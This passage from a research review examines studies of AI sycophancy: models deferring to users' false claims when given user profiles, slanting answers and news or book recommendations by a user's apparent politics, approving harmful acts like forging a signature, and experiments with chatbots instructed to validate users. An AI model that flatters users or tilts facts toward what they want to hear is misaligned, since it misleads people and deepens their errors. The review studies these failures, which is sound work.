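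It's less clear why a fitting profile has this effect. A model might favor answers that please the user, or the profile might make a false claim more believable. For example, a model may give too much weight to a user's medical claim if the profile describes her as a nurse. Both are failures, but only the first is telling people what they want to hear.

The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. The increase was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the rate ranged from 0.18% in the best model to 47.88% in the worst, so for most users the choice of assistant probably matters more than whether its memory is on.

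How the user sounded also mattered. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. If the gun owner makes it plain that he doesn't want an argument, the models are less likely to correct him when he is wrong. People who are protecting an identity may often sound like this, so an assistant could correct them least on the subjects they are most defensive about.

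Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the study a stress test. It used synthetic users and messages designed to elicit mistakes, and the user profile had the most effect when it came immediately before the question. The figures therefore don't show how often a real assistant with an incomplete memory of its user would leave a false claim unchallenged. They also cover many kinds of claim, and only a small share are disputed political facts.

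In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote false factual claims and exaggerated value claims that related to each user's profile. They scored how well models resisted each type of claim, from 0 (complete deference) to 100 (complete resistance). On the factual claims, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without a memory system and between 38 and 44 with one, depending on the system. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. Scores on the value claims fell by similar or slightly smaller amounts.

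These effects are larger than those Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, but there are reasons to discount them for current assistants. There were only 100 factual items, and the models are old or small. The memory systems also retrieved notes about the user even when they were irrelevant to the question, which a better system would do less often. After adjusting for length, the models gave those notes more than twice as much weight as the question itself.

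### Whether the stated facts change

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested assistants in long arguments about contested facts, which none of the tests above did. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 play five kinds of American partisan, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, and argue with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Each character argued in a warm, curious or confrontational tone and never stated an ideology outright. The version of ChatGPT was GPT-4o, which is now old.

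The researchers measured agreement in two ways. First, a partisan ended the conversation with one code word if it judged that it had won the chatbot over, and with another if it gave up. Second, they converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the partisan's messages were to the chatbot's replies. As a baseline, they calculated the same similarity between partisans' messages and replies from other conversations on the same topic. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged on the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

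Much of the agreement in that figure may have been harmless. The mainstream liberal argued that US elections are overwhelmingly secure, and an honest assistant should agree. The right-wing activist argued that people have a right to question official medical claims, which an assistant can accept without saying anything false about vaccines. The code word for agreement also depended on the partisan's judgement. Confrontational partisans recorded agreement less often than warm ones at all five points on the political spectrum, perhaps because they were harder to satisfy. The similarity score can be high even when a reply rejects a claim, because the reply may restate the claim in order to reject it.

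The test of factual confidence is more useful here. After the arguments, in the same session, the researchers asked each chatbot to rate from 0 to 100 how confident we can be that global warming is man-made, that the 2020 elections were secure and that vaccines don't cause autism. Both chatbots gave different numbers depending on the partisan's politics. But Grok's average confidence stayed at roughly 80 or higher on the elections and above 90 on the other two questions, whoever had been arguing with it.

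Differences within that range can still matter. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot tells the volunteer that it is 99% confident in a claim and tells the gun owner that it is 90% confident. The chance of error it gives the gun owner is ten times higher, although it tells both of them that the claim is very probably true.

The researchers also asked for answers in words. When they asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" to more than 85% of liberals and centrists, but to only about 60–70% of extreme conservatives. The other answers typically mentioned concerns or allegations before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. In practically every conversation about vaccines, ChatGPT rejected the idea that they do more harm than good. Its answers about the main cause of global warming showed no political pattern. Grok's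 answers on these two questions varied slightly more but also mostly kept to the scientific consensus.

Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adjust their answers where there is room to hedge. This seems right, and it is worrying for questions like permitless carry, where the evidence is mixed and an assistant can easily slant its answer without saying anything false. A test that uses only settled facts, such as that vaccines do not cause autism, will miss this, because an assistant that wavered on them would be plainly wrong.

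The chatbots also recommended more conservative news outlets to conservatives and more liberal ones to liberals, although Grok suggested Fox News to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did. When the partisans asked for books, 98% of Grok's recommendations of the left-wing writer Naomi Klein went to the progressive. Restaurant suggestions followed stereotypes too. The progressive got 39% of ChatGPT's suggestions of health-food and vegan places, when an equal share would have been 20%. The news recommendations matter more than the restaurant ones, because an assistant that answers the gun owner's question accurately still affects the evidence he sees next if it then recommends a slanted outlet.

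It is hard to say how much of this was a response to identity, because the partisans had argued throughout the session and the chatbots might have been giving way to their arguments instead. Fu and colleagues' results show that these two effects can occur separately. The partisans were also clearer and more consistent than real people, so Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound.

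The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Among several hundred thousand conversations, they found only 3 self-described conservatives and 39 self-described liberals, so they used 60 pairs of politically loaded terms instead, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". They scored the user's words and ChatGPT's words in each conversation from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms), and left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective.

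In 7,674 conversations, each one-point rise in the user's score went with a rise of 0.32 points in ChatGPT's. The figure hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the topic, the user's country and the version of ChatGPT. This shows that chatbots pick up loaded language from real people, which could affect how a reader sees an issue, but it doesn't show that they changed any facts. Repeating the other person's terms is also a normal part of conversation. When the researchers compared conversations by the same user, the slope was steeper, at 0.42, so ChatGPT seems to have been following the user's wording in each conversation more than any settled idea of who the user was. The conversations are also old and involve only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

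### Giving the model an identity of its own

*Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Kahan's gun-control problem, but gave the identity to the model instead of the user. The study assigned eight personas to eight models and asked them to evaluate numerical evidence. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to evaluate the gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited that persona. This figure is relative, so a rise from 40% to 76% correct would be a 90% increase. Personas also made models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

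Models don't seem to behave this way by default. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on models without personas, and the models did not respond as people would be expected to. The two results are compatible, because a model asked to play a partisan can imitate one misreading a table, since its training data contain plenty of writing by partisans.

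An assistant that knows its user is a conservative differs from one told to answer as a conservative. Fu and colleagues tested both in five of their models. An assigned persona strongly influenced a model's initial answers, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion then moved them. So Dash and colleagues' result doesn't show that an ordinary assistant would misread the table for the gun owner. Their result would be more relevant if he told the assistant to think like a member of his club, and the assistant stored that as a standing instruction.

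### Whether tailored answers can still bring people together

In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reached a much more hopeful conclusion, that chatbots pull people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. According to a critic in UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch simulated users discussing political subjects with the main chatbots, and gave half of those users opinions based on survey data. The critic says he then calculated each user's new position as a weighted average of the user's original position (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%).

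Under this rule, the result nearly follows from the arithmetic. Let *D* be the distance between two users before they talk to the chatbot, and *d* the distance between the answers they get. If the users and the answers fall on the same sides, the distance between the users afterwards is

0.8*D* + 0.2*d*,

which is smaller than *D* whenever *d* is smaller than *D*. A chatbot can slant its answers towards each user and still bring them together, provided that its answers are less far apart than the users are.

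Suppose that the gun owner's support for permitless carry is 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the volunteer's is 1. An assistant that tailors its answers gives him an answer at 6 and her an answer at 3. He moves to 8.4 and she moves to 1.4, so the distance between them falls from 8 to 7. If the assistant had given them both the same answer, the distance would have fallen to 6.4. The tailoring assistant therefore leaves them closer together than they would be with no assistant, but further apart than an impartial one would. Burn-Murdoch's conclusion is compatible with nearly all the evidence of tailoring because the two use different comparisons.

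The critic mainly objects to the 20%, which apparently came from a study of models that researchers had instructed to persuade people. That study doesn't show that everyone moves a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot tells them. The critic also objects that the analysis ignores sycophancy. That seems a little unfair, because any sycophancy would show up in *d* if the chatbots responded to opinions users had already expressed.

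A more basic problem with averaging is that it can represent a change of position but not a gain in confidence. If the gun owner is at 9 and the assistant's answer is also 9, the rule leaves him at 9, whereas in the formal models, agreement from a source he trusts makes him more confident. The method would therefore miss amplification unless the assistant was more extreme than its user. Simulating users can't establish whether real people become more confident when an assistant agrees with them.

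### Older and newer models

Newer models seem better at resisting false or flattering claims. GPT 5.1 was the only model in Jain and colleagues' study that did not become significantly more sycophantic with either conversations or profiles, and in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study a profile had far less effect on Claude 4.6 Opus than on GPT-4o Mini. But the models compared differ in size and developer as well as age, and GPT-4o Mini was a cheap, small model even when it was new. The most recent models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, which appeared in October 2026, were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have released newer ones since.

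There is no similar sign of improvement on policy stance. In Törnberg and Schimmel's test, GPT-5 was one of the two models whose answers shifted most for a conservative user. On a separate questionnaire in the same study, GPT-4o was the only one of the six models whose answers stayed left of centre. Among Fu and colleagues' 13 models, identity had far more effect on Kimi K2.5 (2026) than on Llama 3.3 (2024). A more capable model may be better at predicting what a conservative would like to hear. If so, assistants trained to stop endorsing falsehoods could still give the gun owner and the volunteer different advice.

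## Experiments in which assistants were told to agree with users

People's political attitudes become slightly more extreme and more certain after a brief conversation with an assistant told to agree with them. Most of this effect seems to come from hearing facts for only one side. Agreement has larger effects on how people judge their own part in a quarrel, but those experiments compared agreement with criticism, which probably inflates the effects. In the one experiment that lasted for weeks, people with an agreeable assistant became no more certain of their views than people with a neutral one.

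In all these experiments, researchers control the assistant's behaviour with a hidden instruction, such as telling it to affirm whatever the user thinks. They randomly assign people to assistants and compare the groups afterwards.

### Conversations about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiments on political attitudes, which involved 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's perspective and another to question it and open the participant up to alternatives. A third version had no instructions. Participants discussed gun control with these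 three versions, while a control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. Participants rated how much they agreed with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04, according to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. Iyer also reports that the disagreeable chatbots lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group, and according to the preprint's abstract, they lowered certainty too. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

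These changes are small. Suppose the gun owner starts at 80 on a scale from 0 (for gun control) to 100 (against it), and the volunteer starts at 20. If extremity means distance from the middle of the scale, and each of them moves by the average amount after talking to an agreeable chatbot, the gap between them grows from 60 points to a little over 65. Disagreeable chatbots would shrink it to about 55. The choice of comparison matters a lot, because a study that compared only the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots would have found a difference in extremity of almost 5 points, nearly twice the effect of agreement alone.

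Participants who talked to the disagreeable chatbots moved towards the chatbot's side on average, even though they considered it highly biased. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of identity protection, in which people ignore unwelcome evidence and so shouldn't move at all. Participants responded roughly as the woman in the climate example responds to an unwelcome expert if she uses Bayes' theorem. However, the average could hide a committed minority who didn't change their views, and some participants may have softened their answers to seem reasonable after an argument.

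### One-sided facts and praise

An agreeable assistant usually tells a gun owner that he has thought the issue through well and also gives him reasons to believe he is right. Rathje and colleagues separated the validation from the reasons in their third experiment, in which 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the agreeable chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated the participant. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way.

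When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to an agreeable one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to a disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference between the two groups when the chatbots didn't supply facts. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

So praise alone seems to have little effect on political attitudes, just as it did no extra damage in the number game from Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). A gun owner who hears only that he is wise to oppose a handgun ban learns nothing about crime, but five studies supporting his view could strengthen it even if all of them are sound. The formal models predict the same.

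The experiment shows that facts for and against a view push people apart, but comparing the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots can't show how much of the gap comes from each one's facts. The groups were also small for detecting effects of a few points. Even if participants had been split equally between only four kinds of chatbot, each group would have had fewer than 300 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a one-point shift from validation alone.

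### Conversations about personal quarrels

Agreement has larger measured effects when the subject is the user's own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They gave the models 11,587 prompts and calculated the share of explicit verdicts that were favourable. When Reddit readers had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. When users described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

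The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than humans do, is best read as a difference in percentage points. On everyday requests for advice, humans approved 39% of the time, and the 11 models were 38 to 55 points higher, according to a chart that The Decoder describes. A relative increase of 49% would give an approval rate of only 58%, but even the least approving model reached 77%.

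Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit, all of them cases where readers had blamed the person posting. They read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or criticised it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an agreeable or critical chatbot over eight turns. Everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table gives the average rating after agreement minus the average after criticism:

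| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about ones they have just read. A point on a seven-point scale is still a lot for a single conversation. The replies also seem to have affected the messages participants drafted to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, an omission much like leaving out the studies that favour one side of a policy debate.

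Two possible remedies, using a neutral tone and telling people that the reply came from an AI, made no significant difference to these judgements. The agreeable replies were just as influential when they sounded like a machine as when they sounded warm and human. Participants trusted the same words less and rated them lower when they thought that an AI had written them, but their views of the quarrel shifted about as much.

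Warnings may still be useful even though the label failed. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a warning worked because users then knew that the bot might be flattering them. A label that reads only "AI" doesn't include that information, and some people may take it as a sign of impartiality. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the agreeable model as objective, fair or honest. In the second experiment, agreement had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Trust may explain this, although some people may have called the adviser objective because it had already persuaded them.

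A bigger problem is that the experiments had no neutral assistant, so they can't show how much of each difference comes from agreement and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval, which makes a neutral assistant hard to build. If the gun owner describes a quarrel and the assistant doesn't say whose fault it was, he may well take that to mean he wasn't at fault.

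*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a later paper by a team that included several of the same researchers, does make the comparison, in a footnote. Among 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with an agreeable assistant were no more likely to blame the other person, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective, than those who talked with a neutral one. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to apologise to them, but it does suggest that criticism produced a good part of the difference in the earlier study.

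### Self-image and group identity

Cheng and colleagues partly attribute the appeal of agreement to people's wish to see themselves as generous, honourable and morally upstanding. Suppose the gun owner missed his daughter's birthday dinner for a competition at the club and asks an assistant whether that was wrong, hoping to hear that it wasn't. The assistant can help him reach that conclusion by dwelling on how long he had trained and saying little about how she felt. This resembles the slanted answer about permitless carry because in both cases he has something at stake besides the truth, and a selective answer protects it.

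But the quarrel doesn't test his loyalty to any group. His friends at the club may well think he should have gone to the dinner, and he can admit that he should have without letting any of them down. In this report's terms, wanting to be in the right is closer to desirability bias than to identity-protective cognition. Tappin and colleagues warn against treating one as a proxy for the other, and their warning applies to these experiments too.

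The incentives also differ. Kahan's argument that it can be rational to protect a group's belief applies to carry laws. But if the gun owner is wrong about the dinner, his daughter might stop calling, so he has a practical reason to want an honest answer. She can also correct him herself. Nobody is likely to correct his opinion of permitless carry if everyone he talks to about it shares that opinion.

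The assistant also has only the user's account of a quarrel, so it may side with the user partly because that account leaves things out. On gun policy it can consult published research, so missing information is less of a justification for siding with the user. The experiments on quarrels show that agreement can shift a judgement people care about, but the size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a contested fact.

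### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Small effects from one conversation could build up over many, as they do in the simulations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. The researchers assigned them to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group with no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations, each on one of 16 personal topics. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical approval could do real harm in those situations.

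People's certainty in their own perspective stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. It was higher with the agreeable assistant than with the challenging one, but did not differ significantly from certainty with the neutral one. Intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that one might be wrong, was almost identical in the agreeable and neutral groups at the end (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). The agreeable assistant also didn't significantly inflate how people rated themselves relative to the average person. Rathje and colleagues had found that an agreeable assistant did inflate these ratings, for traits such as intelligence and empathy, after one brief conversation about politics.

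People's feelings about the assistant and about each other did change. Participants felt increasingly understood by the agreeable assistant, even though the researchers reset its memory after every conversation. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people using the other two assistants did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people.

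It isn't obvious how this would affect beliefs that people hold for the sake of a group. If the gun owner started taking his worries to an assistant instead of to the club, he might depend less on his friends' approval and feel freer to disagree with them. He might also talk less to his daughter, the person most likely to tell him that the town's purchase permits are working. The trial didn't measure political beliefs, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

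It is somewhat reassuring that certainty did not increase over three weeks, even on topics chosen to bring out the harm. However, the trial could easily have missed an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which might matter across hundreds of millions of users. The assistant also forgot every conversation, so it couldn't learn which arguments a user liked, and we can learn little from the trial about the effects of memory.

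### Which assistant people choose

Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, chose to talk to them when given the option, and viewed them as unbiased. If users like an agreeable assistant and can't see its slant, they could keep using it and keep getting only one side of the evidence.

When people choose between an assistant that agrees with them and one that opposes them, their choice doesn't show whether they want agreement or merely dislike opposition. Some evidence suggests that they dislike opposition. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) compared chatbots that reinforced people's opinions, opposed them or gave a balanced view. People trusted the opposing chatbots significantly less than the balanced or reinforcing ones. An assistant may therefore lose little of its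 users' trust by giving balanced answers.

Even so, many people like agreement for its own sake. In another experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people each had short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabeled assistants, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those people were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice.

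Someone with a personal problem may want sympathy, whereas someone with a factual question usually wants an answer. The majority who preferred the agreeable assistant might therefore be smaller if people were asking about gun laws.

People can still detect sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, a very large difference for this kind of research. The gap was widest for uncritical agreement and much narrower for excitement. This is compatible with Rathje and colleagues' result because noticing flattery is different from noticing bias. The gun owner could find a chatbot's compliments embarrassing and still believe that its account of gun control was fair, particularly if every fact in it was true.

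### Ordinary products, factual beliefs and group loyalty

Telling an assistant to agree seems to exaggerate what products do on some subjects but not others. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the agreeable chatbot endorsed users' conduct about as often as leading products did at the time, so the instruction was realistic for personal quarrels. Rathje and colleagues' own comparison suggests that it was unrealistic for gun control, since GPT-4o without instructions didn't make users' views significantly more extreme. An assistant might fall between the instructed and uninstructed versions if it has a detailed profile of the user, or if the user has made it clear that he doesn't want an argument.

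Experiments that test only two or three levels of agreement can't show how the effect changes as agreement increases. A slight slant might have a small effect, or it might do more harm per sentence than blatant flattery because users are less likely to discount it. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, describes a planned project that could help by giving people assistants tuned to different levels of sycophancy and measuring how far their opinions shift.

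A more basic limitation is that attitudes aren't factual beliefs. No answer to "How much do you support gun control?" is correct, so a more extreme answer needn't be less accurate. The gun owner might oppose gun control more strongly because an assistant convinced him that handgun bans raise crime, or because it reminded him how much he values the right to carry. Only the first would be a change in a factual belief. Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts were responsible makes some change in factual beliefs likely, but their main measures of extremity and certainty don't distinguish it from a change in how much weight people give to their values.

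These results also do not show that group identity was the motive. Participants in the political experiments were fairly evenly balanced between Democrats and Republicans, and most presumably knew where their party stood on guns or abortion, but they also had opinions of their own. If an agreeable chatbot made a Republican surer that gun control is a bad idea, it may have appealed to her loyalty to her party, or it may have given her more reasons for an opinion she already held. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the chatbot's words the same and change what participants believed about their group's position, as Kahan did with evidence.

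*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) comes closer because its GPT-4.1 chatbot was given a party as well as an opinion. A Democrat might talk to a Democratic chatbot that agreed or disagreed with her, or to a Republican one that did either. The researchers compared the two surprising combinations (a dissenting ally and an agreeing opponent) with the two expected ones. Each pair includes one chatbot that agrees and one that disagrees, so agreement alone can't explain a difference between the pairs.

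The surprising conversations reduced political polarization, which the researchers measured by people's feelings about the other party, their beliefs about how far apart the parties are, and their own positions. So the effect of agreement depends on which group it comes from. Identity protection could explain this, since a dissenting ally shows that a person can hold the other view and still belong to the group. But a Democrat who meets a dissenting Democrat also gets evidence that her party is less united than she thought, so she could revise her beliefs about the party even if identity protection played no part. Assistants don't normally claim to belong to a party. The gun owner would have to see his assistant as a member of his group before its dissent could have the same effect.

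## Experiments that compare ordinary assistants with no assistant

An ordinary assistant seems to bring people's decisions closer together, even though it mostly gives them arguments for what they were already inclined to do. In the experiment that suggests this, some people chatted with an assistant before deciding and others decided alone, but few of the decisions had anything to do with group identity. Other experiments compared assistants with web search on political topics and found little difference in what people ended up believing.

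### Thirty decisions with and without a chat

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026. Each person made ten decisions, drawn at random from 30 that economists often study. The 30 included splitting $1,000 between savings and shares, sharing $3 with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and pricing two bags of coffee. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the decision could affect how much somebody was actually paid.

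Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away or to chat first with either an ordinary assistant or a more sycophantic one. The chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, and the user's opening message normally mentioned the leaning. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The only difference between them was an extra instruction telling the sycophantic one to make people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it.

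To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the choices and had a language model record which came up in each chat. The ordinary assistant gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

They then compared people who had leaned in opposite directions on the same task. Without an assistant, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely the choices on a task were spread). With the ordinary assistant, each group moved about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the other, which closed about a fifth of the gap. The table gives changes in standard deviations compared with deciding alone:

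| | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments supporting the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between the groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in the gap between the groups' confidence | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Change in errors on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

The −0.03 could easily be due to chance, so the extra sycophancy removed most or all of the convergence in people's choices but did not make them diverge.

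The more sycophantic assistant did make people who leaned in opposite directions more confident in their opposing views than they would have been alone. After deciding, people rated how sure they were that the best decision lay on one side of a fixed threshold, such as sending more than half of the $3. An assistant can amplify a belief by making someone surer of it without changing what they do, which a study that recorded only choices would have missed.

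Some of the convergence in choices may not be persuasion either. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so a person leaning towards one could only stay put or switch to the other group's. More random choices would therefore also have looked like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices on those three tasks, the overall convergence fell from 0.22 to 0.14 standard deviations. The lower figure is still clearly different from zero and is probably the safer one to use.

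The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only the coffee task showed even weak signs of divergence.

### How slanted advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the assistant. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to it. Choices also converged more in chats where the assistant gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more checkable facts. They did not converge more in longer chats or in chats where the assistant asked more questions. There was no sign that supportive arguments made people more receptive to opposing ones.

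These last results are only correlations. People who were already wavering may have asked the assistant for the other side's arguments, and would have shifted their view anyway. But the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts matter more than praise.

A simple model shows how slanted information could still produce convergence. The assistant has evidence that points to some answer, *s*. It reports *s* + *b* to a user who leans towards a higher answer and *s* − *b* to a user who leans towards a lower one, so *b* is the size of its slant. Users expect a slant of *e* and correct for it. They then average the corrected answer with their own starting view, giving the assistant a weight of *k*. If two users with opposite leanings start a distance *D* apart, the assistant changes that distance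 by

*k* × [2(*b* − *e*) − *D*].

If users expect exactly the slant they get, *b* − *e* is zero and the distance shrinks by *kD*, however sycophantic the assistant is.

In an invented example, the gun owner thinks permitless carry cuts violent crime by 4%, and the gun-control volunteer thinks it raises violent crime by 4%. The assistant's evidence suggests a 2% rise, but the assistant slants its answers by 3 points toward each user's view, so it tells him that crime falls by 1% and tells her that it rises by 5%. Each gives what they learn from the assistant a weight of a quarter in their new estimate. If they know about the slant, both can work out the 2% rise. He then moves to a fall of 2.5% and she moves to a rise of 3.5%, so the distance between them shrinks from 8 points to 6.

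If neither of them suspects any slant, he moves to a fall of 3.25% and she moves to a rise of 4.25%. The distance still shrinks, to 7.5 points. Users who don't suspect a slant end up further apart only if it is more than half the initial distance between them, which is 4 points here. The same condition applies to the averaging rule behind John Burn-Murdoch's simulations. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that users correct for sycophancy, because they could converge without correcting for it.

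The researchers' best evidence of correction is that people who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for everyone else. Regular users may have learned what slant to expect. But they also found the chats more useful, so they may instead have given the assistant more weight. In the model, more weight (a larger *k*) also increases convergence, as long as the unexpected slant is not too large.

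A better test would change what people expect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) comes close. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to read a general warning before talking to a language model that tried to shift their attitudes or beliefs. In one study, another group also learned the model's specific motives. The intervention gave some protection, as the title indicates. People can therefore discount a slanted source when warned about it, but this doesn't show that they do so without a warning, or that they would discount a source that agrees with them.

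The model also assumes that users only want to be right. Suppose the volunteer corrects for the slant, but the gun owner wants to protect his standing at the club. He ignores the assistant because even its slanted answer is less favourable to permitless carry than his own view. His estimate stays at a fall of 4%, hers still moves to a rise of 3.5%, and the gap between them shrinks to 7.5 points. Ignoring unwelcome advice would weaken the convergence but not reverse it. The two would move further apart only if the assistant gave him an answer more extreme than his own, or if he treated its agreement as a reason to go further.

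### Experts, other assistants and what users ask for

In a survey, Conlon and Schwardmann described the 30 tasks to 249 experts, including economists, psychologists and computer scientists, and most did not expect this result. When asked to assume that the assistant was sycophantic, 82.3% predicted that it would make choices diverge. Only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. The question drew attention to sycophancy, which may have made the experts more pessimistic. Still, most of them expected harm from these tasks, so critics can't easily argue that nobody would have.

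The ordinary assistant was fairly typical of what people use. The researchers sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024.

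However, the comparison with 102 models tested only each model's first reply to a stranger, so it can't show how one-sided an assistant becomes once it has information about its user. A real assistant may have months of conversations to draw on, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models left more false claims unchallenged when given a fitting profile.

Cheng and colleagues warn that users' preferences give developers a reason to train for sycophancy. To test whether people prefer a more sycophantic assistant, Conlon and Schwardmann asked them after each chat whether they would like the same chatbot again for a later task, and acted on the answers of a small random share of them. About 65% said yes. The figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic assistant, although the difference could be due to chance. People also rated it less useful and less enjoyable, by less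 than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

This is consistent with the finding that people prefer agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, because both assistants here were agreeable. People may already get about as much agreement as they want. It is less clear how much they would want in a conversation about politics, where being told they are right may be more of the appeal.

The researchers also found no sign that people seek out an assistant on the decisions where it does most harm. People were keener to use it on tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less keen on moral ones. If that held outside the experiment, the gun owner would be more likely to ask his assistant how a carry law affects crime than whether he should support the law. The question about crime is a better one to ask an assistant, but a slanted answer to it would also do more damage to his factual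 beliefs.

### How close the tasks come to politics

Perhaps four of the 30 tasks touch on subjects that American political parties disagree about. In these tasks, people rate their support for a bill, say how much the government should spend to cure a disease, decide whether to take money from the winner of a contest and give it to the loser, and say what payment they would accept instead of a carbon offset.

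None of the four includes a question about a contested fact or shows people what their own side thinks. The bill would raise every household's income by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation, and the task presents it as the joint work of Democrats and Republicans. This wording removes a partisan's most obvious reason to defend a position, which is loyalty to their party. The tasks with correct answers involve subjects such as coloured marbles, tax brackets and dividing a budget between milk and juice.

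The carbon task also had backwards button labels, which linked a smaller payment with valuing the offset more. People seem to have followed the misleading labels consistently. Leaving the task out made the overall convergence slightly larger.

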